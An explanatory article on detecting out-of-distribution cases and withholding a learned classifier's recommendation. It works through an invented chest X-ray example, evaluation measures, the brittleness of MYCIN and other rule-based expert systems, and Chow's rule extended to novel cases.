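# Detecting out-of-distribution cases and withholding a learned system's recommendation

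## What it means for a system to recognise a novel case

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of telling whether a case comes from a different distribution than the examples a machine-learning system learned from. A system that advises people, for instance on a diagnosis, produces a recommendation for any input in the right format, including inputs that resemble nothing in its training data. A detector gives each case a score that is higher the less familiar the case is, and above a set threshold the user gets a warning or no recommendation at all. Rule-based expert systems had a similar weakness decades earlier, but Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, date the term "out-of-distribution detection" to 2017. They also point out that anomaly detection, novelty detection, outlier detection and open set recognition are closely related but developed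 separately. Withholding a recommendation is also called "abstaining", "rejecting" or "deferring".

### One patient, from X-ray to recommendation

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier for chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on images with four labels: pneumonia, tuberculosis, lung cancer and no disease. A patient comes in with sarcoidosis, a disease in which small clumps of inflamed tissue form, often in the lungs, and which can look a lot like tuberculosis on an X-ray. No training image carried that label. (The patient, the classifier and their numbers are invented. The steps are the usual ones.)

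The network receives the X-ray as a grid of pixel values. It condenses the grid into a list of internal numbers, called features, and uses them to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each answer. Suppose the logits are 4 for tuberculosis, 2 for lung cancer, 1 for pneumonia and 0 for no disease. A function called softmax turns them into percentages by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Tuberculosis gets e⁴ / (e⁴ + e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 54.6 / 65.7, or 83%. Lung cancer gets 11%, pneumonia 4% and no disease 2%. The system recommends the answer with the highest percentage, so the screen reads "tuberculosis, 83%".

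Softmax converts the four logits into percentages that must add to 100%, so it cannot output "none of these". The 83% estimates how likely tuberculosis is if the patient has one of the four conditions. This patient has none of them, but the percentage doesn't reflect that. Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Subtracting 10 from all four would make every score very low, but the percentages would still be 83, 11, 4 and 2.

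Training a model only on cats and dogs implicitly assumes that no other classes exist, which Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls the closed set assumption. This assumption is hard to remove by adding a "something else" class, because the developers would need training images of everything else, and the set of unknown classes has no bound.

Other designs score cases less restrictively but can still mistake a novel case for a familiar one. The chest X-ray system in *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* computes a separate probability for each of 15 labels, so the probabilities need not add to 100% and can all be low at once. One of its checks flags an image when even the highest probability falls below a threshold. This check helps with an image that matches none of the labels, but much less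 with sarcoidosis that looks like tuberculosis. Prototype classifiers compare a new case with stored typical examples. According to the survey *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a rare pathology or a different scanner can lead to a forced match with an unrelated prototype.

Cases like the invented patient's also occur in practice. Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, studied classifiers that identify tumours from chemical marks on their DNA. They collected 33 clinical samples of tumours that they knew to be outside the training data. A neural-network classifier gave 14 of the 33 a confidence above 0.9, the level required for clinical use. This shows that a classifier can be highly confident when the correct answer is not among its options, but not how often this happens, because the team picked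 samples on which the hospital's deployed model had already failed.

So the detector needs its own number, a novelty score, which is higher the less a case resembles the training data. Later sections cover how to compute it. In Valdenegro-Toro's notation, where s is the score and λ is the threshold, a case counts as familiar if s < λ and as novel if s ≥ λ. Suppose the sarcoidosis patient scores 0.60. With a threshold of 0.50, the system withholds "tuberculosis, 83%" and the doctor reads the X-ray unaided. If the threshold is 0.75 instead, the doctor sees that wrong recommendation without a warning.

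With two thresholds, a system can give the recommendation when the novelty score is below 0.50, flag it between 0.50 and 0.75, and withhold it above 0.75. The sarcoidosis patient would then get a flagged recommendation. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage* (Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, whose outcomes are acceptance, specialist review and deferral. Its score combines several measures of the classifier's uncertainty and is not strictly a novelty score. The right choice of threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

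### Which cases count as novel

A case is familiar, or in-distribution, if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and novel, or out-of-distribution, if it comes from a different one. "Distribution" here covers both the inputs X (the images) and the answers Y (the diagnoses), and either can change.

Under **covariate shift**, the inputs change but the right answer for a given input does not. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) writes this as P(X) differing between training and test while P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, when a pneumonia patient's X-ray comes from a new scanner, the image looks different, but "pneumonia" is still correct and still on the list of labels. Under **semantic shift**, the right answer is missing from the list, as with sarcoidosis, so the system cannot give it however well it chooses among the four labels.

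The correct output can also change while the input stays the same. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a cough with cold-like symptoms, for which the likely diagnosis was different during the COVID-19 pandemic than before it. A novelty score computed from the input alone cannot detect such a change.

Most of the field thinks a detector should not react to covariate shift. *COOkeD* (2025) counts covariate-shifted inputs as familiar because the classifier should be able to handle them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, add that engineers deliberately build networks whose output stays stable under small changes in the image, so it is odd to use that same output to detect such changes. Yang and colleagues accept the mainstream view but make an exception for high-risk tasks such as medical image classification, where a system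 may have to reject anything that deviates from its training data.

The skin-lesion results lend some support to that exception. Shakir and colleagues tested their classifier on smartphone photographs showing the same four diagnoses as the image collections used in its development. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each diagnosis, fell from 76% on those collections to 62% on the photographs. The mix of diagnoses changed too, but a substantial gap remained after the team equalised it, so the classifier did not handle the photographs as well as it should have been able to.

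Novel cases can closely resemble the training data (near novelty) or plainly differ from it (far novelty). For the chest X-ray classifier, an X-ray of a hand is far novelty, while sarcoidosis is near, as unseen diseases tend to be. Authors agree that near novelty is harder to detect, but they define the boundary differently. Valdenegro-Toro defines it by distance from the training set. *COOkeD* defines it by type of change, so that near novelty is a purely semantic shift and far novelty also involves a large covariate shift. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) applies near and far to each type of shift separately.

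Familiar but ambiguous cases are easy to confuse with novel ones. If an X-ray shows a shadow that could be pneumonia or lung cancer, a system may correctly give the two diagnoses similar probabilities, such as 50% and 45%, even though it has been trained on many such cases. Li and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about which label is right from uncertainty about whether the case belongs to the training distribution. Either can be high while the other is low. For example, a classifier for cats and dogs may label an aeroplane with great confidence if the image happens to contain a feature that separates cats from dogs. In their test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, familiar photographs that fit several labels got markedly higher uncertainty scores than other familiar ones. When they compared these ambiguous photographs with novel ones, the novel photograph scored higher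 in only about 60% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

The other is the rare familiar case. An unusual form of tuberculosis may have only a handful of examples among thousands of training images. It is still inside the training distribution, though in a sparse region, and the correct diagnosis is one the system can give. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) had to decide how few examples make a condition novel. Of 225 skin conditions, they counted the 26 with at least 100 cases each as familiar and the other 199 as novel. The cut-off, which they took from earlier work, was reasonable, but nothing about the diseases themselves puts the line at 100.

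Whether a case is novel depends on the training set and the task, and in any test the evaluator chooses which data represent the unfamiliar. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) observes that infinitely many situations could qualify as "unknown". A system can also be right about a novel case. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) stresses that the usual evaluation does not depend on the classifier at all, so a detector gets credit for rejecting a novel case even when the recommendation was right.

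Evaluators can also be wrong about which cases are novel. Researchers had tested classifiers on "novel" document types that included receipts. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a widely used collection of scanned documents, found that receipts were already part of the collection's "budget" category. The collection's makers had never published definitions of the categories, so the researchers had none to check against. Alom and colleagues avoided a similar mistake by checking for overlap first. They found six tumour classes in both of their datasets and counted those as familiar.

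### Ten cases and four measures

The table lists ten invented cases for the chest X-ray classifier, ordered by novelty score. The new-scanner case counts as familiar under the mainstream convention.

| Case | True condition | Recommendation | Correct? | Counted as | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pneumonia, typical | Pneumonia | Yes | Familiar | 0.05 |
| 2 | No disease | No disease | Yes | Familiar | 0.10 |
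| 3 | Tuberculosis, typical | Tuberculosis | Yes | Familiar | 0.20 |
| 4 | Silicosis (scarring from stone dust) | Tuberculosis | No | Novel | 0.25 |
| 5 | Lung cancer, ambiguous shadow | Pneumonia | No | Familiar | 0.30 |
| 6 | Tuberculosis, rare form | Pneumonia | No | Familiar | 0.55 |
| 7 | Sarcoidosis (the patient above) | Tuberculosis | No | Novel | 0.60 |
| 8 | Pneumonia, new scanner | Pneumonia | Yes | Familiar | 0.70 |
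| 9 | Pulmonary fibrosis | Pneumonia | No | Novel | 0.80 |
| 10 | Hand X-ray, uploaded by mistake | No disease | No | Novel | 0.95 |

**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random novel case scores higher than a random familiar one. Four novel and six familiar cases make 24 pairs. Silicosis outscores three familiar cases, sarcoidosis outscores five, and pulmonary fibrosis and the hand each outscore all six. The novel case therefore scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC involves no threshold, it is convenient for comparing detectors but of little use for predicting whether any one patient will get a recommendation.

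**FPR95** (the false positive rate at 95%) is the share of novel cases that get through when the threshold is set to let through 95% of familiar cases, so lower is better. With only six familiar cases, letting through five would be 83%, so all six have to pass and the threshold must be just above 0.70. Silicosis and sarcoidosis score below that, so two of the four novel cases get through and the FPR95 is 50%. Real detectors can do far worse. For skin diagnoses outside the four-item list, Shakir and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.502 and an FPR95 of 97% with a score based on the classifier's top percentage.

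**Coverage** is the share of cases on which the system gives a recommendation. At a threshold of 0.50, it gives one on cases 1 to 5, so coverage is 50%. At 0.75, it gives one on cases 1 to 8, so coverage is 80%. Some authors count only familiar cases, which would make coverage 67% and 100% here.

**Selective risk** is the average loss, here the error rate, on the familiar cases where the system gives a recommendation. At 0.50, those are cases 1, 2, 3 and 5, and one error gives a risk of 25%. At 0.75, there are six such cases, and two errors give a risk of 33%. Even in this small example, risk rises with coverage, as it usually does. *SelectiveNet* (2019) plots risk against coverage to describe a system's whole profile.

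Selective risk leaves out errors on novel cases. At a threshold of 0.50, the silicosis patient also receives a wrong recommendation, which the 25% does not include. In total, two of the five recommendations given are wrong. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) addresses this by first setting a minimum share of familiar cases to let through and a maximum share of novel ones, then finding the lowest selective risk within those limits. Its example limits are 70% and 20%. The detector in the table cannot meet both at any threshold, because passing the required five of six familiar cases also means passing silicosis, which is a quarter of the novel cases.

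All these figures depend on the "counted as" column. If a stricter evaluator counted the new-scanner case as novel, the AUROC would rise from 0.83 to 0.92 and the FPR95 would drop from 50% to 20%, even though no score had changed. If the new-scanner case instead kept its original label and a second X-ray of a hand, also scored at 0.95, replaced the silicosis case, the AUROC would be 0.96, but the sarcoidosis patient would still have a score of 0.60.

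## How rule-based expert systems failed on unforeseen factors

The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s gave advice by applying rules that human specialists had supplied. One of the best known, MYCIN, was developed at Stanford University and advised doctors on antibiotics for meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Such systems could give a firm recommendation even for a kind of patient the specialists had never considered.

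### How MYCIN reached a recommendation

MYCIN used about 450 if-then rules and 1,000 further facts in tables, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of a book by its builders. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* shows the rules applied to a real patient, a 34-year-old man with meningitis, though his doctors did not use MYCIN to treat him. One rule is roughly that if a patient more than ten days old caught bacterial meningitis in hospital, has had no neurosurgery and has no organisms visible on the stained sample, then the cause may be *E. coli* (0.75), *Klebsiella* (0.5) or one of two other bacteria.

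The program worked backwards from its goal. To choose a drug, it had to identify the likely organisms, so it took each rule with a conclusion about organisms and checked the rule's conditions. If a condition was unresolved, it looked for other rules that could settle it, and prompted the doctor if there were none. The doctor answered 43 questions in this session, mostly with a single word or number, and could type "unknown" when information was missing.

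The numbers in the rule are certainty factors. A factor of 0.75 means roughly that the evidence closes three quarters of the gap between the present belief and complete certainty. The rule about hospital infections brought the certainty of *E. coli* to 0.74, and another rule, about a low white-cell count, raised it to 0.93. MYCIN finished with a list of four bacteria to treat and recommended ampicillin and gentamicin, with doses calculated from the patient's weight.

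The certainty factors that MYCIN gave to possible organisms did not have to add up to 1, so they could all stay low. MYCIN chose drugs only after finding at least one organism that needed treatment, and if neither the cultures nor the rules had pointed to one, it would not have prescribed any. But a high factor meant only that the evidence favoured one organism on a fixed list of 120, not that the rules covered that kind of patient.

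MYCIN performed well within its subject. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, collected prescriptions for ten difficult meningitis cases from MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, three less senior people and the doctors who had treated the patients. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a program. The raters found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for the faculty specialists and 30% for a medical student. The best faculty member got 62.5%, two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN, so it is safer to conclude that MYCIN matched the specialists than that it beat them. MYCIN also prescribed effective treatment for the actual cause in all ten cases, which five of the nine human prescribers failed to do.

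All ten cases were meningitis, which MYCIN's builders had prepared it to handle, so the trial could not show how it would perform on other conditions. The builders stopped work on the infectious-disease rules in 1978, and MYCIN never went into routine use. They blamed the cost of the computers, the narrow range of diseases it covered and its awkward interface.

### "Unrecognized response"

McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called expert systems "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually failed to recognise their own limits. Two of his examples from MYCIN show what a simple check for unfamiliar input can and cannot do.

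Scientists came to understand the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia, only after MYCIN was finished. When a user typed the name of a new bacterium like this one, MYCIN displayed "unrecognized response". This is a crude novelty check, equivalent to a novelty score of 0 for an answer on MYCIN's list and 1 for any other, with a threshold between them. The check allowed for misspellings (in the sample consultation, MYCIN corrected "MAEL" to "MALE"), but it could not measure how similar a new bacterium was to a known one.

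When McCarthy told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but as McCarthy explains in *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, the damaged intestines lose fluid while the antibiotic is working, and the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were over. MYCIN recognised the organism and had a drug for it, so nothing in the input triggered a refusal. The program had variables for bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs but none for illness or death, and its rules led from findings to treatments without predicting what would happen to the patient.

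The vocabulary check also looked at each answer separately. McCarthy once told MYCIN that a culture from a male patient came from amniotic fluid, the fluid around a foetus, and the program accepted it. "Male" and "amniotic fluid" were both on its lists, and it had no check to reject the pair. The answers contained enough information for a better check to have caught this case, and probably the cholera case too, since an infection of the intestines is neither meningitis nor a blood infection.

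McCarthy expected a physician who received MYCIN's cholera advice to know that the diarrhoea needed treatment and to look elsewhere for how to treat it, so he did not claim that the advice would have killed a real patient. In the discussion printed with *Common Sense Reasoning*, the lecture's last part, he said that the physician was supposed to supply the common sense and that it was unclear whether MYCIN needed any of its own. The experts he consulted also disagreed about this. Some would have let doctors buy MYCIN if someone kept it up to date, while others thought it was far from usable because it could not identify its own limitations.

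### A rule without its reason

A program might do better if it could tell when one of its rules no longer made sense. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) explains why MYCIN could not. Clancey had tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students and found that the program could show a rule but not the reason for it.

His main example is MYCIN's rule "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." Doctors avoid giving the drug to young children because it settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, which people consider a harm. The rule included only the child's age and the ban, not the reasoning that connects them.

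Suppose that a six-year-old has an infection that may be fatal, and tetracycline is the only available drug that would work. A doctor who knows the reason for the ban can weigh stained teeth against death and prescribe the drug. In Clancey's words, "You can deliberately break the rule because you understand it." MYCIN would exclude tetracycline, as it would for a child with a mild infection, because the rule's only condition is that the patient is under eight. The rule contains nothing about teeth, so the program could not weigh the staining against the danger of the infection.

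The builders could have added an exception for life-threatening infections, but only because this exception is easy to foresee. Knowing the reason for a rule also helps with exceptions that nobody has listed. For example, if a new form of tetracycline did not settle in bones, a doctor who understood why the drug was banned would see that the ban need not cover the new form.

Leaving the reasons out made sense because the steps between the drug and the teeth are the same for nearly every child, so going through them each time would usually add nothing. Clancey found that doctors, too, often struggled to explain rules they followed. It is also unclear how much of the reasoning to store, since a full account of the tetracycline rule would soon have to include the theory of chemical bonds. Some of MYCIN's rules did come with a written justification, but the program could only print it for the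 user, not reason with it.

Clancey uses examples to show convincingly that MYCIN lacked information that experts use in exceptional cases. He did not test a system that had this information, so his examples don't establish how often such a system would have noticed the exceptions.

### More rules, a stated scope and common sense

The most direct remedy was to write more rules. The best example is R1, later called XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to check orders for its VAX computers. It added or replaced parts where necessary and drew diagrams of how an order's components, typically about 90, fitted together. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, report that it grew from about 700 rules to about 3,500, which took more than 50 person-years of work. By then it configured over 97% of VAX-11 orders, faster and more accurately than the staff had. Maintenance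 remained expensive, but the company gained far more than it spent.

Somewhat less than 40% of the added rules made major refinements to what the program already did. About 35% covered new types of computer, and about 15% extended the task, for instance to laying out cables. Much of the growth therefore came from changes in the products and the job, and the rules would never be complete. A team at the company sorted the reported problems and assigned people to fix them. This works well when mistakes are noticed and do not do too much harm. A wrongly configured computer might have to wait for a part, and the next customer would benefit from the new rule. If a medical program gets its rules about cholera only after a mistake, the correction comes too late for the first patient.

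A new rule can mention only what the program has a term for. *Major Lessons from This Work* describes missing concepts as harder to repair than missing rules, and reports that the builders were always tempted to add more rules before rethinking the framework. Automatic checking had the same limitation. In *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe describe a program that checked whether the rules of ONCOCIN, an adviser on cancer treatment, covered their whole domain. Checkers of this kind look for combinations of permitted inputs that no rule matches, so they cannot detect a factor that is missing from those inputs.

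Another remedy was to state the program's scope and rely on users to respect it. A doctor who used MYCIN only for meningitis and blood infections would never have asked it about cholera. McCarthy thought that programmers tend to regard users as idiots, which might explain some of the worry about doctors being misled. But Bobrow and colleagues note that systems like MYCIN often did not specify the limits of their knowledge. A statement of scope can also exclude only the kinds of case its writers thought to mention, so it might not exclude the six-year-old with a deadly infection, who could have exactly the disease MYCIN was built for.

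The most ambitious remedy was to give programs the general knowledge that people fall back on. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, wrote that a large program was brittle when it met a problem "not foreseen by its builders". They proposed to spend the next decade building a huge store of everyday knowledge, called CYC. It would contain encyclopaedia facts as well as things that an encyclopaedia assumes readers know, such as that an object cannot be in two places at once. When its specialised knowledge ran out, the system would turn to more general knowledge or to an analogy with another field. For example, a program with no rule for a disease might compare the disease to an enemy in a war and try to contain it.

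General knowledge would address the cholera case, because a system that connected cholera with fluid loss, and fluid loss with death, could flag a treatment plan consisting only of tetracycline. However, the 1985 article described planned work, and it postponed testing its ideas about analogy until CYC had enough knowledge to draw on. Language models have since learned much of this everyday knowledge from text. But even a program with general knowledge can't apply it to an unusual circumstance that nobody enters.

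### What learned systems share with MYCIN

Learned systems are better at handling cases that fall between the ones their developers considered. One MYCIN rule that Clancey reproduces gives viral meningitis a certainty factor of 0.7 if the protein level in the spinal fluid is below 41, and 0.4 if it is slightly higher. A network trained on many patients would normally change its estimate gradually as the protein level rose. It can also interpolate, giving a reasonable answer for a combination of findings that matches no training case and that nobody would have written a rule for.

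The same flexibility removes MYCIN's crude protection. The chest X-ray classifier has no list of known words to check the sarcoidosis patient's image against, so it has no built-in "unrecognized response". Developers have to add a substitute, such as a novelty score computed from the classifier's own outputs. Clancey's criticism still applies to an ordinary classifier, which learns that certain image features go with tuberculosis but is not given the reasons.

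Both kinds of system share a further limit, which a better detector cannot remove, because the decisive factor in a case may not be among the system's inputs. Clancey describes an outbreak of meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area caused by *Coccidioides*, a fungus from the San Joaquin Valley. People normally caught it by going to the valley, but this time, according to newspapers, freak winds had carried the fungus to the Bay Area, and people fell ill without having travelled. Clancey writes that MYCIN's rules could not diagnose such a case. A rule printed in the sample consultation suggests why, since it registers exposure to the fungus by whether the patient "has been to an area that is endemic" for the disease. A patient who had stayed at home would truthfully answer no, as most patients do, and MYCIN had no question about the wind.

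More generally, let *x* be everything the system receives about a case, and *u* a factor it does not receive. The system computes both its recommendation and its novelty score from *x* alone, so two patients with the same *x* get the same recommendation and the same score, however much they differ in *u*. If *x* has the same distribution among novel and familiar cases, so does the score, and the AUROC is 0.5. More training data or a more sophisticated score would not help, because the difference between the two groups is not in the input.

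Suppose 100 patients have identical answers on MYCIN's form, including "no" to the question about travel, and that 2 of them have the valley fungus in a normal year but 40 do after the winds. A system that recommends the usual treatment for all of them would be right 98 times in the normal year and 60 times after the winds. Its novelty score would be the same for all 100 patients in both years, so any threshold would either let through all the recommendations made after the winds, including the 40 wrong ones, or withhold them all, including the 60 right ones.

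This limit applies only if the unrecorded factor leaves the inputs looking ordinary, and often it leaves a trace. The silicosis patient in the earlier table got the disease from stone dust. An X-ray classifier never receives a patient's job history, but the scarring may look slightly different from tuberculosis, and a sensitive detector could pick up the difference. An outbreak can also show up in case counts when each patient looks ordinary, for example if fungal meningitis suddenly becomes common among people who have not travelled. Detecting this requires comparing patients, and McCarthy points out that MYCIN never compared the infections of two patients.

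People can also deal with unrecorded factors by mentioning them. McCarthy gives the example of a customer who orders a bird cage. The builder may assume that the bird can fly, so if it is a penguin and the cage needs no top, the customer has to say so. A doctor who had read about the winds could have told a colleague about them, but MYCIN accepted only answers to its own questions. Its builders knew that doctors found this irritating, but reasoned that the program would eventually ask about everything relevant to its rules, so that "in a logical sense, volunteered information is unnecessary". The Bay Area outbreak is a counterexample, because MYCIN had no question about the relevant fact.

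## When withholding is the better choice

When a system withholds its recommendation on an X-ray, the doctor spends more time on the image and may make a mistake that the system would have prevented. Withholding is therefore worthwhile only if its expected loss is lower than that of recommending. C. K. Chow worked out this comparison for familiar cases in 1970, and researchers have since extended it to novel ones.

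### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong recommendation has a loss of 1, a correct one 0 and a withheld one c. If the system's top answer has probability p, recommending it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the system should withhold it when 1 − p is greater than c. With c = 0.2, one wrong recommendation is as bad as five withheld ones, and the system should recommend only answers with a probability above 80%. If a shadow on an X-ray is 50% likely to be pneumonia and 45% likely to be lung cancer, recommending pneumonia has an expected loss of 0.5, so the system should withhold it and the doctor should read the image unaided.

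The probability does not have to be exact. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that at c = 0.2 the decision is the same for 88% as for 96%, so the system only has to determine whether p is above 80%. The cost can also vary from case to case, as in the formal version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). For example, the cost of withholding may be higher at night, when no specialist is available.

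If some mistakes are worse than others, the expected loss r(x) for an input x is the sum of the recommendation's losses under each possible diagnosis, weighted by the probability of that diagnosis, rather than 1 − p. Suppose that overlooking lung cancer has a loss of 5 and any other mistake has a loss of 1. The classifier gave the sarcoidosis patient probabilities of 83% for tuberculosis, 11% for lung cancer, 4% for pneumonia and 2% for no disease. Recommending "tuberculosis" then has an expected loss of 0.11 × 5 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.61. This is the lowest expected loss of the four answers, but if withholding has a loss of 0.2, the system should withhold its recommendation.

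If every mistake has a loss of 1, however, the expected loss is only 0.17, and Chow's rule lets the wrong recommendation through. Lowering c to 0.1 would stop it, but the system would also withhold every familiar-case recommendation whose probability is between 80% and 90%. The underlying problem is that the 17% leaves out the risk that the patient has none of the four listed conditions.

### Adding novel cases

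*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* derives a rule that includes this risk. It needs a loss for each combination of case and decision:

| | Familiar case | Novel case |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommend** | r(x) on average | e₂ |
| **Withhold** | e₁ | e₃ |

Let q be the share of novel cases among all the cases the system receives. Let f(x) be the density of familiar cases at x, which is roughly how common inputs like x are among familiar cases, and let n(x) be the same for novel cases. An input like x then comes from a familiar case with weight (1 − q) f(x) and from a novel case with weight q n(x). Multiplying these weights by the losses gives a total for each decision:

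- Recommend: (1 − q) f(x) r(x) + q n(x) e₂
- Withhold: (1 − q) f(x) e₁ + q n(x) e₃

The system should recommend when its total for recommending is the smaller one. Subtracting q n(x) e₃ from both totals, dividing by (1 − q) f(x) and writing g(x) for the ratio n(x)/f(x) turns this condition into:

r(x) + (e₂ − e₃) × q/(1 − q) × g(x) < e₁

By Bayes' theorem, q/(1 − q) times g(x) is the odds that the case is novel. The left side is therefore the expected loss if the case is familiar, plus the odds of novelty times the extra loss from recommending on a novel case. If there are no novel cases, q is 0 and only Chow's rule remains. If familiar cases never produce an input like x, g(x) is infinite and the system should withhold.

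Suppose that withholding costs 0.2 on any case, a recommendation on a novel case costs 1, and 5% of cases are novel. The rule then becomes r + 0.042 × g < 0.2. Here are three cases:

| Case | r | g | Chance that it is novel | Left side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and ordinary | 0.02 | 1 | 5% | 0.06 | Recommend |
| Clear but unusual | 0.02 | 10 | 34% | 0.44 | Withhold |
| Ambiguous | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.30 | Withhold |

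The classifier is 98% confident about the clear but unusual case, so Chow's rule would allow the recommendation. But inputs like this are ten times as common among novel cases as among familiar ones, which raises the chance of novelty from 5% to 34%. Recommending therefore has an expected loss of 0.66 × 0.02 + 0.34 × 1, or about 0.36, while withholding has a lower expected loss of 0.2. The system should also withhold its recommendation in the ambiguous case, but only because its answer is likely to be wrong, since the case is almost certainly familiar.

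The recommendation for the sarcoidosis patient, with r = 0.17, now fails the test even if g is only 1, because 0.17 + 0.042 is just over 0.2. It takes much less suspicion of novelty to justify withholding an answer that only just satisfies Chow's rule than to justify withholding a confident one.

These decisions are sensitive to numbers that a hospital may not know. If novel cases made up less than about 2.2% of the total, the system should recommend on the clear but unusual case instead of withholding. It should also do so if half of its recommendations on novel cases were right, because e₂ would then be about 0.5 and the left side would fall to 0.18. That accuracy is plausible under covariate shift but not under semantic shift, so treating every novel case as a certain error could make the system withhold too often.

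The losses themselves are also hard to set, partly because a doctor's time and a patient's health come in different units. *Reject option models* therefore also covers the approach described earlier, which sets limits on performance instead of e₁, e₂ and e₃. The best score has the same form there, r(x) plus some multiple of g(x), so the need to weigh error against novelty does not depend on putting a price on withholding. (How to set a threshold without known costs is the subject of a later section.)

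### When a disease is missing from training

With the losses above and a loss of 1 for every mistake, the combined rule amounts to a confidence threshold that rises with g. The top answer needs a probability above 80% plus 4.2 percentage points for each unit of g. If g is 1, the threshold is 84%, and if g is more than 4.75, even complete certainty is not enough. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) derives the same rule in different notation and examines what goes wrong when a fixed confidence threshold replaces it.

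They considered a classifier whose training data lack one class, and a detector whose only aim is to withhold on cases of that class. They proved that the best detector withholds when the classifier's confidence is above a certain level, whereas a confidence threshold withholds when confidence is too low.

Take two patients whose true probabilities are known:

| Patient | Sarcoidosis | Tuberculosis | Lung cancer | Classifier's confidence in tuberculosis |
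|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 38% | 2% | 38/40 = 95% |
| B | 2% | 74% | 24% | 74/98 = 76% |

Even a perfectly trained classifier that has never seen sarcoidosis divides 100% of the probability among the other diagnoses. Patient A's probability of tuberculosis rises from 38% to 95% because the classifier leaves out sarcoidosis, which is very likely for this patient. With a threshold of 80%, the system recommends "tuberculosis" for patient A and withholds its recommendation for patient B. If the aim is to withhold recommendations for people with sarcoidosis, it should have done the opposite.

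The result does not make high confidence a general sign of novelty, because the level in the best rule differs from case to case. The proof also ignores mistakes on familiar diseases. If those count too, withholding from patient B is reasonable at a penalty of 0.2, since "tuberculosis" would be wrong 26% of the time. The only bad decision is then the one for patient A.

In another of their examples, the listed classes are all equally likely. An X-ray classifier with four answers, none of them sarcoidosis, would then give each answer 25%, whether the chance of sarcoidosis was 1% or 99%. No threshold on that 25% can separate the two situations.

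### Why one score is not enough

Once a hospital has settled on the losses and the share of novel cases, it can add r and a weighted g into a single score and set one threshold. The right weight depends on those losses and that share, so no fixed weight can suit every hospital. A score that contains only r or only g leaves out one of the reasons for withholding.

*Reject option models* illustrates this with artificial data, where both distributions are known exactly. The cases are points on a line. Three familiar classes are centred at −1, 1 and 3, and the novel cases cluster tightly around 3, where the classifier is usually confident. Each detector had to let through at least 70% of familiar cases and at most 20% of novel ones. A detector that used r alone could not do this at any threshold. One that used g alone could, but 15.7% of the recommendations on familiar cases were wrong. The best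 weighted sum of r and g reduced this to 13.3%. Both g alone and the weighted sum had an AUROC of 0.88, so that measure did not show the improvement.

A simpler design recommends whenever r and g are each below their own limit, but it misses cases where two moderate doubts add up to enough to justify withholding. In the worked example, r must be below 0.2 when g is 0, and g must be below 4.75 when r is 0. The sarcoidosis patient, with r = 0.17 and g = 1, satisfies both limits but fails the combined rule.

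Even so, separate checks can do better than one. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, tested them on OpenOOD, a standard collection of image tests. Adding a novelty score to the classifier's confidence helped considerably with far novelty but only marginally with near novelty. They also found that CutMix, a training technique that pastes parts of one image into another, made a classifier better at detecting handwritten digits as novel but worse at detecting its own mistakes on familiar images.

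The gain from a second score depends heavily on how well that score approximates g. Franc, Paplham and Prusa, who had also written *Reject option models*, measured this in *SCOD* (2024) with a classifier for ImageNet photographs. Their measure weights errors on familiar photographs and the share of novel ones let through equally, then averages the result over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. For novel photographs of categories close to ImageNet's, confidence alone scored 17.5, an estimate of g alone scored 14.1, and the weighted sum of the two scored 6.1.

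That is a large improvement, but the estimate of g came from a model trained on other photographs from the same novel collection. When the team combined confidence with existing novelty scores, the best combination in their main comparison scored 17.0, barely better than confidence alone. The theory is right about what a detector needs, but these results suggest that ordinary novelty scores provide little of it when the novel cases are close to the training data.

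### The unknown distribution

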